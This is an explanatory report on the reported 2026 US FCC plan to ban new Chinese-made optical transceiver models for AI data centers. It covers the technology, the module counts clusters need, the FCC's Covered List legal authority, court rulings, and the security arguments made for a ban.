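# The proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers for AI data centers

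## What optical transceivers do and what the FCC is reported to be planning

An optical transceiver is a small plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light for a fiber, and back again. AI data centers need very large numbers of them to connect servers, switches and AI chips, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models (carried by Gulf Times as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, 2026). The reported aim was to prevent Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in US data centers. Reuters's four anonymous sources said the FCC could still modify or shelve the plan. The FCC had still not addressed the plan publicly when Reuters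 covered it again on 10–11 November (carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*, 2026). No published rule had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026.

Officials hoped to publish the measure before the end of 2026, and it would take effect on publication. *美国被曝拟禁止进口中国新型号光模块* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), relayed a fuller version of the August story, in which three sources described a ban on all new Chinese-made models with exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers. The FCC had already taken similar action on drones, routers, robots and inverters. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials, who expected any ban to work through the Covered List, the FCC's public list of communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable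 national security risk. They said the administration was still weighing whether to act, whereas Reuters reported that it was already drafting the measure.

### Inside the module

A module is a metal-cased stick, roughly the size of a finger, that slides into a socket on the front of a network switch or in a server's network card. One end has electrical contacts and the other connects to the fiber. Each module both sends and receives data.

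To send data, the switch or network chip drives it into the module over several parallel electrical lanes. Even a few centimeters of circuit board distort a signal at these speeds, so a signal-processing chip measures the distortion, undoes most of it and restores the timing. A laser produces a steady beam of infrared light, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness in step with the corrected electrical signal. Current modules use four levels of brightness instead of just on and off, so each pulse carries two bits. A lane rated at 100 gigabits per second sends about 53 billion pulses a second, or 106 gigabits. The extra six gigabits are overhead, mostly for error correction.

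At the far end, a photodetector turns the arriving light into a weak electric current, which an amplifier strengthens. The receiving module's signal-processing chip must then determine which of the four levels each pulse was sent at. Four levels are closer together than two, so a little noise can make one look like the next. This is largely why fast modules need such a capable chip.

Some makers build the laser and modulator on one piece of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light efficiently. Others use a separate laser and form the modulator in silicon, an approach called silicon photonics. The cheapest short-range modules have no modulator and vary the current to the laser instead. A module's parts often come from several countries. Many of the signal-processing and analog chips in Chinese modules come from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*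 on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

The last important part is a microcontroller, a small processor that runs the module's firmware. It sets the laser current, monitors the temperature and the strength of the light, and reports the module's type to the host switch. The switch communicates with the microcontroller over a slow management connection, separate from the data lanes, and can usually load new firmware over the same connection. Data traffic does not normally pass through the microcontroller, but the microcontroller configures the chip that handles the traffic.

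### What the speeds mean

Modules are named for their data rate in each direction, with G standing for gigabits per second and T for terabits per second. Each generation doubles the rate of the last, from 400G to 800G, 1.6T and 3.2T. Engineers do this by adding lanes or making each lane faster. Most of the increase has come from faster lanes, because a module has room for a limited number of them.

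| Module | Typical construction | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400G | 4 lanes of 100 gigabits, or 8 of 50 | Older generation |
| 800G | 8 lanes of 100 gigabits, or 4 of 200 | Shipping in volume |
| 1.6T | 8 lanes of 200 gigabits | Deliveries accelerating |
| 3.2T | 8 lanes of 400 gigabits, or 16 of 200 | Not yet in large-scale commercial shipment |

*光模块、PCB接连被传限制，海外政策扰动被放大，多方解读来了* (2026), a mid-October report by the newswire 财联社 (Cailian Press), described the market for the three faster speeds. Lanes of 400 gigabits are still largely in development. 华尔街见闻 reported that GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, received $300 million from the US government in 2026 for silicon photonics research aimed at that lane speed. In an October client note quoted by Reuters, the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected production of 3.2T modules to ramp up only in 2028, with widespread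 installation following in 2029.

These generations matter because the reported ban would block new models but not old ones. The business magazine 财经 (Caijing), in *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026), noted that the first reports did not define "new model". In its interpretation, 800G modules are already approved, early 1.6T modules are borderline, and 3.2T modules would clearly be new.

### Why copper runs out

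Copper cable can carry the same signals, and data centers use it wherever the distance is short enough. But fast signals weaken quickly in copper cable. High-frequency current flows mostly near the surface of the conductor, which raises the resistance, and the insulation around the wire absorbs energy. Both losses grow with frequency and compound with distance, so a cable that delivers one-hundredth of the power after two meters delivers one ten-thousandth after four. Glass fiber still delivers about nine-tenths of the light after a kilometer.

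Faster lanes therefore require shorter copper cables. The Ethernet standards provide for about three meters of passive copper at 50 gigabits per lane, two meters at 100 and one meter at 200. A meter or two is only enough to connect equipment within a rack or to the next one. Cables with amplifying or retiming chips in their ends reach somewhat further, but connections across the hall have to be optical.

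Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026) says optics are preferred because transceivers are faster than copper wiring and use less energy. That is fair for long runs, but over a meter copper uses less energy, since a passive copper cable draws almost no power and an 800G optical module draws around 15 watts. Operators would keep far more copper if it could carry signals farther.

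### How many modules a cluster needs

The number of modules depends on the shape of the network. If the operator wants every AI chip in a cluster to be able to send at full speed at the same time, each switch below the top tier needs as much capacity to the tier above as it has from below. With one network port per chip and k ports per switch, two tiers can connect k²/2 chips and three tiers can connect k³/4. With 128-port switches, two tiers can connect 8,192 chips and three can connect 524,288, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a third tier.

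In a network of N chips with three tiers of switches, each chip has one link to the first tier, for a total of N links. Full bandwidth requires another N links between the first and second tiers and N more between the second and third, bringing the total to 3N. A fiber link has a module at each end, so the network needs up to 6N modules, or 600,000 for 100,000 chips.

Real clusters often need fewer modules. If the chips are close enough to their first switches to use copper cables, a third of the optical links disappear and the total falls to 400,000. Some modules serve two links from one switch socket. If every switch in the all-optical network used them, the total would be 350,000, with 100,000 at the chips and 250,000 at the switches. Using both copper cables and two-link modules would bring the total to 200,000, or two modules per chip.

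Reuters wrote in November that some data centers need "millions" of transceivers. Two million modules would serve about 333,000 chips at six modules per chip, or a million chips at two per chip. A figure in the millions is therefore plausible for the very largest AI sites but too high for an ordinary data center. Spare modules, separate storage networks and chips with more than one port, among other things, push the count above six per chip. A single company can buy millions of modules. 华尔街见闻 reported that Google ordered 12 million optical modules in April 2026 for several generations of clusters built on its own AI chips, though these modules sit next to the chip rather than plugging into the front of a switch.

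### Chronology of the proposal

- 22 July 2026: The FCC adopts an order on components made by companies on the Covered List. This is a separate measure from the reported transceiver ban.
- 4 August: Reuters publishes the first report of the draft ban. POLITICO follows within a day.
- 7 August: The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES opens a topic page, DIGITIMES's *US ban on Chinese optical transceiver modules* (2026), which describes the FCC as "reportedly considering" restrictions.
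- 11 August: Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts the story under a headline that treats the plan as a proposal and gives China 56% of the global market.
- 13 August: The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, writes to the FCC asking it not to list optical transceivers.
- Some weeks after the August report: Microsoft and a handful of other companies meet White House science-policy and National Security Council staff to warn of supply problems. Reuters gives no exact date.
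- 11 September: The July order on components appears in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal.
- 24 September: Senators introduce S.5548, a bill to restrict federal purchases of certain optical transceivers for critical systems. Its purchasing ban would begin five years after enactment.
- 8 October: Shares in Chinese optics companies fall on talk of an FCC restriction.
- 13 October: The order on components takes effect.
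- Mid-October: The preliminary agenda for the FCC's meeting of 29 October has seven items, none of them a ban on Chinese transceivers.
- 10–11 November: Reuters reports that the FCC is working on the ban and has not addressed it publicly. Two sources say that a threshold of 3.2T is under consideration.

The word "proposes" in the headline of 11 August is misleading. When the FCC proposes a rule, it normally publishes a notice and invites comments, and it had not done so for transceivers. Other coverage was more careful. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* still described the FCC as only considering restrictions. The October agenda is weak evidence against a planned ban. An FCC bureau, acting on national security determinations from elsewhere in the government, had added foreign-made drones and routers to the Covered List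 by public notice. A transceiver ban could come the same way, without appearing on a meeting agenda.

### What DIGITIMES meant by "avoid"

*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), published on 15 September, refers to the curbs in the July order on components, as its opening sentence shows. That order had appeared in the *Federal Register* four days earlier. The title alone could suggest that the transceivers were no longer at risk of any restrictions.

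That order, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), deals with logic-bearing hardware components, the agency's term for parts that contain processing logic, such as chips and communications modules. The FCC will no longer authorize a device containing such a part made by a company on the Covered List if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company. The restriction applies only to new authorizations.

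Transceivers from the leading Chinese manufacturers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fall outside the order because neither company was on the Covered List when the order came out, as 华尔街见闻 noted at the time. A Chinese module could still be covered if a listed company such as Huawei had made one of the chips inside it.

Two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had named optical transceivers among the parts that could expose American infrastructure to spying. The institute had suggested a broader rule covering components from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have included every module maker based in China. The FCC declined to adopt it for lack of support in the record, but reserved the right to reconsider it.

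Some Chinese coverage, including 华尔街见闻, wrongly reported that the July order had brought transceivers under the Covered List. According to the order's text, the FCC has no authority to add to the list on its own initiative. A brokerage report quoted by 财联社 found that Chinese-made modules were still not on the list as a separate product category as of 8 October. The reported draft would change that. In November, two months after the DIGITIMES headline, Reuters' sources said the FCC was still working on the draft.

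## How the FCC can block imports of equipment

The FCC's power over imports grew out of its job of preventing radio interference. Until 1968 it could act only against people already using a device that interfered with radio reception, according to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). That year Congress added section 302 to the Communications Act, letting the FCC set rules for devices and making it unlawful to manufacture, import, sell or ship any that break them. The FCC applies these rules through equipment authorization, an approval that most electronic devices emitting radio-frequency energy need before anyone imports or sells them in the United States.

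Two later laws turned this interference check into a national security tool. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act), which became law in March 2020, created the Covered List. At first, listing equipment only stopped carriers from spending FCC subsidies on it. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 then ordered the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the agency adopted rules to do so in November 2022.

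### From a security finding to an import ban

Before the FCC can list equipment, another part of the government must determine that the specific equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The Secure Networks Act accepts this determination from only a few sources. It can come from an interagency body with national security expertise, a security agency such as the Defense or Homeland Security department, or the Commerce Department acting under an executive order on technology supply chains. The Act also adopts the finding Congress made in the defense authorization act for 2019, which named Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera.

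The Act also requires that someone could use the equipment to redirect or read user data or to disrupt a network remotely, or that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk in some other way. The last condition is so broad that the others are nearly redundant. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to limit its rule on components to parts that can route or read data. The FCC refused, citing that broad condition, and noted elsewhere in the same document that recent determinations had included concerns about dependence on foreign suppliers. A determination on transceivers could therefore be based on dependence on Chinese suppliers, even if no one has shown that any module can read the traffic it carries.

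Next, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau publishes a notice adding the equipment to the Covered List. For foreign-made routers, the notice came out on 23 March 2026, three days after the date of the determination. An entry can be producer-based, naming a maker such as Huawei, or production-location, covering a class of equipment made in a particular place, whoever makes it. The router entry is a production-location entry, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments can grant time-limited exemptions from it, called Conditional Approvals.

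Once the notice is out, no new model that fits the entry can get an authorization. Private certification bodies do most of the application review on the FCC's behalf. Applicants must sign a statement that their equipment is not on the list, and the FCC can revoke an authorization if the statement is false. Anyone who imports or sells a model without the authorization it needs violates section 302, so the FCC can keep a product out of the country without issuing an import ban.

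### Why the FCC cannot list equipment on its own

Most coverage, including *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026), reported that the FCC was drafting a ban. The FCC can draft the notice, but it cannot make the finding on which the notice depends, because the Secure Networks Act requires the list to rest solely on determinations from the authorized sources (FCC, *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2025). The order mentions one narrow exception, in which Congress told the FCC to list certain drone equipment if no security agency had ruled on it within a year.

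In the 2026 proceeding on components, Chris McGuire, who supported tighter rules, asked the FCC to list every chipmaker that Congress had restricted from federal procurement in the defense authorization act for 2023. The FCC replied that it lacked the authority to do so, but that if an authorized source made a determination about those companies' communications equipment, the FCC would refuse to authorize any device containing their chips.

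The FCC could also, in principle, restrict Chinese transceivers through an ordinary rule, without a new determination, but this would be slower because it requires a public rulemaking. The agency claims independent authority under sections 302 and 303 of the Communications Act to refuse authorizations on security grounds, and it relied on that authority for its July rule on components. A court might not accept so wide a reading of a law about radio devices. Reuters's sources expected the measure to take effect on publication, which fits a Covered List entry much better than an ordinary rule.

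### What a listing leaves lawful

A listing would not stop a data center operator from using Chinese modules it has already installed, or from buying more of the models authorized before the listing. Certifications, the stricter form of authorization, last indefinitely, though the FCC has asked whether authorizations should expire after a period such as ten years. A supplier may also sell an "electrically identical" version of an authorized device under another model name without a new authorization. The FCC is reconsidering that rule too, because some sellers have used it to avoid enforcement.

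This protection weakens once a maker changes the product. FCC rules forbid changes to the design, circuitry or construction of a device that is on the list, or that would fall under an entry once changed. Read literally, the rule also covers firmware updates. The FCC's engineering office has waived it for listed drones and routers so that they can receive firmware and security updates until January 2029. It also granted one-year waivers for some hardware changes to consumer routers when parts ran short. Without similar waivers for transceivers, a maker that switched to another laser or chip supplier during a shortage could lose the right to sell the altered module.

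In July, the FCC proposed making the update waivers permanent, but the draft text appears to contain a mistake. One condition limits the permanent waivers to equipment listed by who produces it, whereas the existing waivers are for drones and routers, which the FCC listed by where they are produced. If the FCC adopted that wording, the permanent waivers would not cover transceivers listed by production location.

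The FCC can also stop further imports and sales of equipment it has already authorized, under a procedure created by its October 2025 order. The equipment remains legal to use. The agency must first take public comment and weigh the public interest. In a statement attached to the July order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote that the agency had finalized such a ban in June 2026 for equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. On 21 July it proposed another, for military-grade foreign drones. A transceiver ban would therefore not initially stop imports and sales of existing 800G modules, but the FCC could later use this procedure to do so.

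Imports in small quantities might remain possible. Current rules let a company import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and product development. The FCC has proposed cutting this to 40 units for listed equipment. It would still allow imports for re-export or for the federal government's own use. Under the 40-unit limit, a cloud company could test a banned 3.2T module but could not import enough of them to build a cluster.

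### Whether a transceiver needs an authorization

The FCC's role in authorizing optical transceivers is less obvious than its role in authorizing Wi-Fi routers. The agency's rules define radio-frequency energy as ending at 3,000 gigahertz, and the infrared light in a data center's fibers has a frequency of roughly 200,000 gigahertz or more, so the light itself is outside the FCC's authority.

The FCC has authority over optical transceivers because of their electronics. Their chips switch billions of times a second and leak radio noise, so the FCC classes the module as an "unintentional radiator." An unintentional radiator counts as a "digital device" if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. A modern module runs at tens of billions of pulses a second, several million times that threshold.

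A digital device can reach the market in three ways:

| Route | What the supplier must do | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Submit test data to a certification body and obtain an FCC ID number | Searchable FCC database |
| Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) | Test the device, vouch for it and keep the records; a party in the United States must take responsibility | None |
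| Exemption | Obtain no authorization for the part itself, although the finished system must comply | None |

A transceiver is unlikely to need certification, which is mainly for devices that transmit radio signals on purpose. It therefore either needs SDoC or falls under the exemption for subassemblies. That exemption covers parts that sit wholly inside the housing of another digital device, but it excludes peripherals, which include internal parts that connect the device to outside equipment by wire or cable. The rules are better read as requiring SDoC for pluggable modules, because suppliers sell them separately, one end is exposed at the front of the switch, and their whole purpose is to connect to other equipment.

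It is not certain that a transceiver module needs its own FCC authorization. Most of the module sits inside the switch, and a lawyer could argue that a glass fiber is neither a wire nor a cable under a rule about radio noise. Makers' data sheets commonly cite the FCC's emission limits, which is consistent with a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) but does not prove that the law requires one. The July order does not settle the question. Co-packaged optics, in which the manufacturer builds the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip, look much more like an exempt subassembly, so the authorization would apply to the switch.

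The answer makes little difference for new models, because the FCC's prohibition applies to listed equipment whether it would otherwise go through certification or SDoC or be exempt. The agency has proposed rewording the rule to cover "all equipment" so that it leaves out no other category.

Whether a module went through SDoC or was exempt could matter a great deal for existing models. A listing would leave an SDoC authorization in place, but the supplier of an exempt module would have no earlier authorization to rely on. If a listing removed the exemption, a ban meant for new models could therefore stop imports of 800G modules already on the market. The FCC's proposed import rule would make this problem worse, because listed equipment could enter for ordinary sale only with a valid authorization. 财经's view that 800G modules are "already approved" assumes that they went through SDoC. The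 FCC could remove the doubt by stating in its notice that models on sale before a certain date remain lawful. It would have good reason to do so, since the reported draft is aimed at new models.

SDoC would also make it hard to tell old models from new ones at the border. The supplier files nothing with the FCC, so a customs officer has no FCC ID to look up, and the date of the declaration appears only in company records. The FCC decided in 1996 that filing would add paperwork without improving compliance. In July 2026 it wrote that it could no longer presume that testing was competent, and proposed that suppliers register every SDoC device under a public number. The importer is normally responsible for an imported SDoC device. For a Chinese module, that could be the maker's American subsidiary, a distributor or the data center operator.

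Another FCC proposal could affect suppliers outside China by requiring certification for every device in a "Covered List sector", which the agency defines as a category of equipment that is wholly or partly on the list. If Chinese-made transceivers went on the list, new modules from an American maker such as Coherent would need certification too, even though the ban would not apply to them. The FCC has asked whether to limit the requirement to equipment from foreign adversary countries.

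### The order, the notice and the reported draft

News coverage often treats three separate measures as one. The Third Report and Order and the Third Further Notice are both parts of one document, FCC 26-50. The other measure, the reported transceiver draft, is not part of that document.

| | Reported transceiver draft | Third Report and Order | Third Further Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Probably a Covered List entry | Final rule | Proposals and questions |
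| Subject | New Chinese-made transceiver models | Devices containing certain components from listed companies | The authorization system in general |
| New security determination | Needed for a listing | Not needed | Not needed |
| Timing | First reported on 4 August 2026; no published text | Adopted on 22 July; in effect from 13 October | Published on 7 August; comments due by 8 September |

The FCC adopted the order 13 days before Reuters first reported the draft, so the order's omission of transceivers is not evidence about the draft. The publication dates help explain the confusion. The FCC (2026) published the notice in the *Federal Register* three days after Reuters's first report, with replies to comments due by 21 September, and published the order there separately on 11 September. Three days later, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post*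 report that the final rule left transceivers out, and presented this as a relief for the industry.

#### What counts as a logic-bearing component

The order's definition of a logic-bearing hardware component covers any physical component, from a single chip to a complete system, that uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 cycles a second, or that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC took most of the wording from its definition of a digital device. The new definition does not cover housings, simple resistors, plain cables or battery cells without control circuits.

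Industry groups had complained that the term was too vague for them to know which parts it covered. There is little doubt that it covers transceiver modules, as well as the signal-processing chip and microcontroller inside them. The rule can therefore block a new switch that contains a Huawei module, or a new module that contains a Huawei chip.

The order's operative text does not mention optical transceivers. The FCC mentions them when it summarizes comments by McGuire and by David Feith and Michael Sobolik, the two Hudson Institute scholars, and in two other places. In its cost analysis, it cites a market research page on the leading transceiver companies, including Coherent and Innolight, and notes that none is on the Covered List. In the notice, it asks whether applicants should have to disclose the origin of only a few critical components, such as semiconductors and optical transceivers.

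The FCC's cost estimate for the order does not cover a ban on Chinese transceivers. The agency estimated that the order would cost no more than $300 million at first and under $40 million a year after that. It based those figures on the cost of displaying FCC IDs on shopping websites, and it expected the component rule to affect few companies, partly because the big transceiver makers were not listed.

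#### Where the component rule stops

In paragraph 20 of the order, the FCC declines to bar components from unlisted companies and ties the component rule to specific national security determinations. Commenters had said it would be hard to trace every part back to a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction.

The component rule also doesn't apply to entries that list equipment by where it is made. A company that makes routers abroad does not become a listed company because foreign-made routers are on the list, so other products can still use its chips. Likewise, if the FCC listed Chinese-made transceiver modules as a class, Innolight's components could still go into other equipment. But if it listed transceivers made by Innolight, a rival's module containing an Innolight logic component would also become ineligible for new authorizations.

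The October 2025 order has its own component rule, which bars devices containing "modular transmitters" that are on the Covered List. A modular transmitter is a radio part, such as a Wi-Fi or cellular module, that the FCC can authorize separately and that a manufacturer then builds into a larger product. Optical transceivers are also modules that transmit, but the rule does not apply to them because they do not send radio signals.

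The notice could still affect transceivers indirectly. One proposal would require applicants for certification to list the hardware and software in each device, including who made each component, where it was made, and what share of the value came from each place. The FCC estimates that the hardware list could cost up to $10,000 per product. A switch maker seeking certification would have to disclose any Chinese optical parts in its switches, which would make later restrictions easier to enforce.

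### What Hikvision v. FCC decided

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, issued the main court ruling on the Covered List in April 2024. The American subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of surveillance cameras, had challenged the FCC's 2022 rules.

The companies lost on their larger argument, that their products did not belong on the list at all because cameras are not essential to broadband service. The court held that Congress had ratified the contents of the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, so the companies could not contest their inclusion under the earlier law. The FCC quotes this holding in its October 2025 order.

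They won a narrower challenge, to the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure. Their entry covers equipment used for certain purposes, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure, which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" a long list of sectors and functions. The court called this "unjustifiably broad" and found it implausible, for instance, that every asset connected to food and agriculture was critical to national security. It struck down the definition and sent it back to the FCC, but accepted the government documents the agency had drawn on. In July 2026 the FCC adopted a narrower definition without the phrase "connected to".

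The ruling would give a transceiver ban only limited protection, because the court relied on Congress having endorsed the list in 2021. That endorsement could not cover entries added later, so a company challenging a new transceiver entry could argue, as Hikvision and Dahua were unable to, that its products are not "communications equipment" under the Secure Networks Act. The Act defines the term as equipment essential to advanced communications service, which broadly means broadband. Modules in a carrier's network easily fit that definition, but modules that connect AI chips inside a private data center fit it less well.

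The part of the case that the FCC lost could also matter, depending on how the government words an entry. *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* (Li, 2026) described the plan as a ban on new Chinese-made models used in data centers. If the entry were limited to data centers, the FCC would have to define that use, and the court has shown that it will examine such definitions closely. An entry covering all Chinese-made transceivers would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict many modules unrelated to AI.

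### Whether class-wide listings exceed the FCC's powers

The industry's legal objection predates the transceiver reports. In *FCC Expansion of Covered List to Include Foreign-Made Routers* (2026), a letter to Carr dated 20 May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and seven other trade groups objected to the router listing, arguing that Congress did not intend the Secure Networks Act to ban whole product categories without a clear link to a foreign adversary. They wrote that the FCC had treated allies as potential adversaries and gone well beyond its authority by listing routers from every foreign country. They also asked which technical risk the agency was trying to address.

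The letter does not analyze the text of the Act, but the text gives the groups' position some support. It directs the FCC to list equipment "produced or provided by any entity" when there is a determination that such equipment from such an entity poses an unacceptable risk. This could require a judgment about particular producers. But "any entity" could also include every producer in a class, and the router entry depends on that reading.

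The FCC explains its authority most fully in the July order, where it defends the component rule. It argues that section 302 lets it regulate devices in the public interest, and that courts have long allowed it to consider national security as part of that interest. Section 303 also lets it regulate the "external effects" of radio apparatus, which the FCC takes to include effects on national security. The court rulings it cites support a broad view of the public interest, but they concerned subsidies for carriers' equipment and the operating rights of Chinese carriers. They therefore do not show that a law about radio interference authorizes a ban on a whole class of hardware.

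The FCC has a simpler defense for a Covered List entry because the Secure Networks Act requires it to list equipment once an authorized source has made a valid determination. That source judges the risk, which answers the charge that the FCC is inventing threats. However, this defense does not settle whether Congress intended a determination to cover an entire product class.

A ban limited to Chinese transceivers would be easier to defend than the router listing, because the associations mainly complained that the listing wasn't tied to a foreign adversary. Their question about the technical risk would remain, and so would the doubt about whether equipment inside a private data center counts as communications equipment.

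Even a successful lawsuit might bring importers little relief. Under the FCC's rules, Hikvision and Dahua cannot get new authorizations until the agency approves a plan to keep their equipment out of prohibited uses. After the court struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure in April 2024, the agency would not approve any plan until it had a new definition, which it adopted 27 months later.

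## The case for a ban

Efforts in Washington to restrict Chinese optics began well before the FCC's reported draft. In October 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider investigating leading Chinese photonics companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Commerce Dept. must protect U.S. silicon photonics industry*. Commerce drafted limits on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, but the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing, according to Lawfare.

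The committee has since openly backed the FCC plan, urging the agency in a social media post quoted by AsiaOne to "move forward and keep new (China)-linked optical transceivers out of our networks." Other supporters, including David Feith, Michael Sobolik and Chris McGuire, have mostly argued for broader measures that would include transceivers. All three commented in the FCC's proceeding on components. Feith was senior director for technology on the National Security Council in Trump's second administration. McGuire held a senior technology post there from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations page *Chris McGuire*.

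Supporters of a ban argue that a hostile supplier could use its modules for spying or sabotage, that relying on one country's factories is a weakness even if no module is compromised, and that restricting equipment early costs less than removing it later. The argument about spying and sabotage requires evidence about what a module can do and what its maker might do with it. The argument about dependence requires only evidence about supply, and the argument for acting early requires evidence about the cost of removal.

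### Spying and sabotage

The ban's reported aims closely resemble those of the shelved Commerce measures. Two sources in *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*, a February 2026 Reuters story carried by The Standard, said officials wanted to keep Beijing from stealing sensitive data and from gaining access to connected systems that it could later use for sabotage. In the same story, Feith warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty." He was describing Chinese-linked data center hardware in general, six months before the transceiver plan became public.

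There is good evidence that China prepares for this kind of disruption. Lin (2026) cited the US intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the assessment, the agencies warn that China can use cyberattacks to disrupt American critical infrastructure, or gain access to do so later. They expect that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transportation.

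Supporters can argue for a ban without showing that Innolight or Eoptolink wants to help Chinese intelligence, because the government could demand their help under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations to support state intelligence work. The Wilson Center's *Competing Visions for the Future of the Internet*, on fiber-optic infrastructure, argues that Chinese law can also weaken a vendor's security even if the vendor means no harm. For example, a 2021 regulation gives makers of network products two days to report newly discovered flaws to the government, so it may learn of a flaw before customers have a fix.

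The weaker part of the argument is the step from Chinese intentions to transceivers. Sobolik (2026) makes that step for Chinese memory chips in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China's Chip Chain*. He writes that the chips are "not passive devices", because they receive firmware updates that a foreign adversary could manipulate, and that compromised chips could allow persistent access or data theft. Transceivers also run firmware, so his reasoning extends to them. But their updates normally arrive through the host switch, so an attacker would need either to plant the code before delivery or to get a malicious update past the operator.

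In *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, an article for the trade publication Network World, Schuman (2026) quoted consultants who disagreed about how serious the security risk is. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, pointed to the firmware, memory and management interfaces in modern modules. She warned of corrupted updates, falsified diagnostic readings and, at worst, interference with critical infrastructure during a political crisis. Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese models "thin." Neither cited a case of a compromised module, and Schuman describes the concern as valid but hypothetical.

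The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, made a broader case in an August comment to the FCC, arguing that Chinese equipment poses both an espionage and a sabotage threat to American networks. FDD recommended refusing authorization to any device with components from a Covered List company or sector, with a staggered timetable to limit the cost. The comment does not mention transceivers, but if the FCC listed them as a class, FDD's approach would extend beyond finished modules to other equipment built with listed parts.

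FDD also wants the FCC to make existing authorizations expire and to revoke them more easily. It would require a new authorization even for minor software and firmware updates to already approved equipment from listed companies and sectors. To support this, FDD cites the FCC's observation that such older equipment is "often functionally identical" to the same firms' newly banned products. This similarity is a problem for the reported draft, which would cover only new models. An 800G module has the same kind of microcontroller and management connection as a 3.2T module, so the ban would leave most of the alleged spying risk in place for years. Supporters who accept that limit are relying on arguments about cost and timing as well as security.

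### Innolight and the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Zhongji Innolight to its annual 1260H list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. A company can qualify through direct ties to China's armed forces or by contributing to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military.

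The process had taken at least eight months. In October 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended to the congressional defense committees that eight companies be added to the 1260H list, including Innolight and Eoptolink. The Pentagon posted a new list in February 2026 and withdrew it minutes later, according to Semafor's *Pentagon blacklists some of China's biggest tech firms*. Caixin's *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Nio to Chinese Military-Linked List* (2026) says the department released and retracted the document twice before finalizing it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's summary, names Innolight, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among 17 new parent companies. Eoptolink, which Feinberg had also recommended, is not among them.

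Cleary Gottlieb, in *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), describes a general ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies, but expects little practical effect at first because of the kinds of companies on the list. B2B News reports in *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026) that limits on purchases through third-party suppliers follow a year later. Morrison Foerster, in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), also describes a restriction on defense contractors' lobbyists and warns of possible Treasury action.

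| Activity | Effect of Innolight's listing |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon contracts directly with Innolight | Generally prohibited from 30 June 2026 |
| The Pentagon buys Innolight products through another supplier | Restrictions due in June 2027 |
| A defense contractor uses a lobbyist who also lobbies for Innolight | The contractor becomes ineligible for Pentagon contracts from 30 June 2026 |
| A cloud company buys modules for its own commercial data center | No restriction |
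| An American investor buys Innolight shares | No restriction, but a higher risk that the Treasury adds Innolight to its own list of Chinese military-linked companies |
| Innolight brings a new model to the US market | No change to FCC authorization |

The Wire China's *Zhongji Innolight* says American companies will no longer be able to use Innolight's components in any product used by the military. That is broader than the ban on direct contracts, and the limits on indirect purchases do not start until 2027. Even under that broader restriction, Google and Nvidia, which the article names as customers, could keep buying Innolight's components for commercial use.

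Innolight has denied the military designation, according to the engineering news site Electronics360. The Department of Defense (2026) published the list in the *Federal Register* on 10 June and stated that the named companies met the legal requirements. The notice does not give the evidence on each company, so outsiders cannot weigh the Pentagon's finding against the denial.

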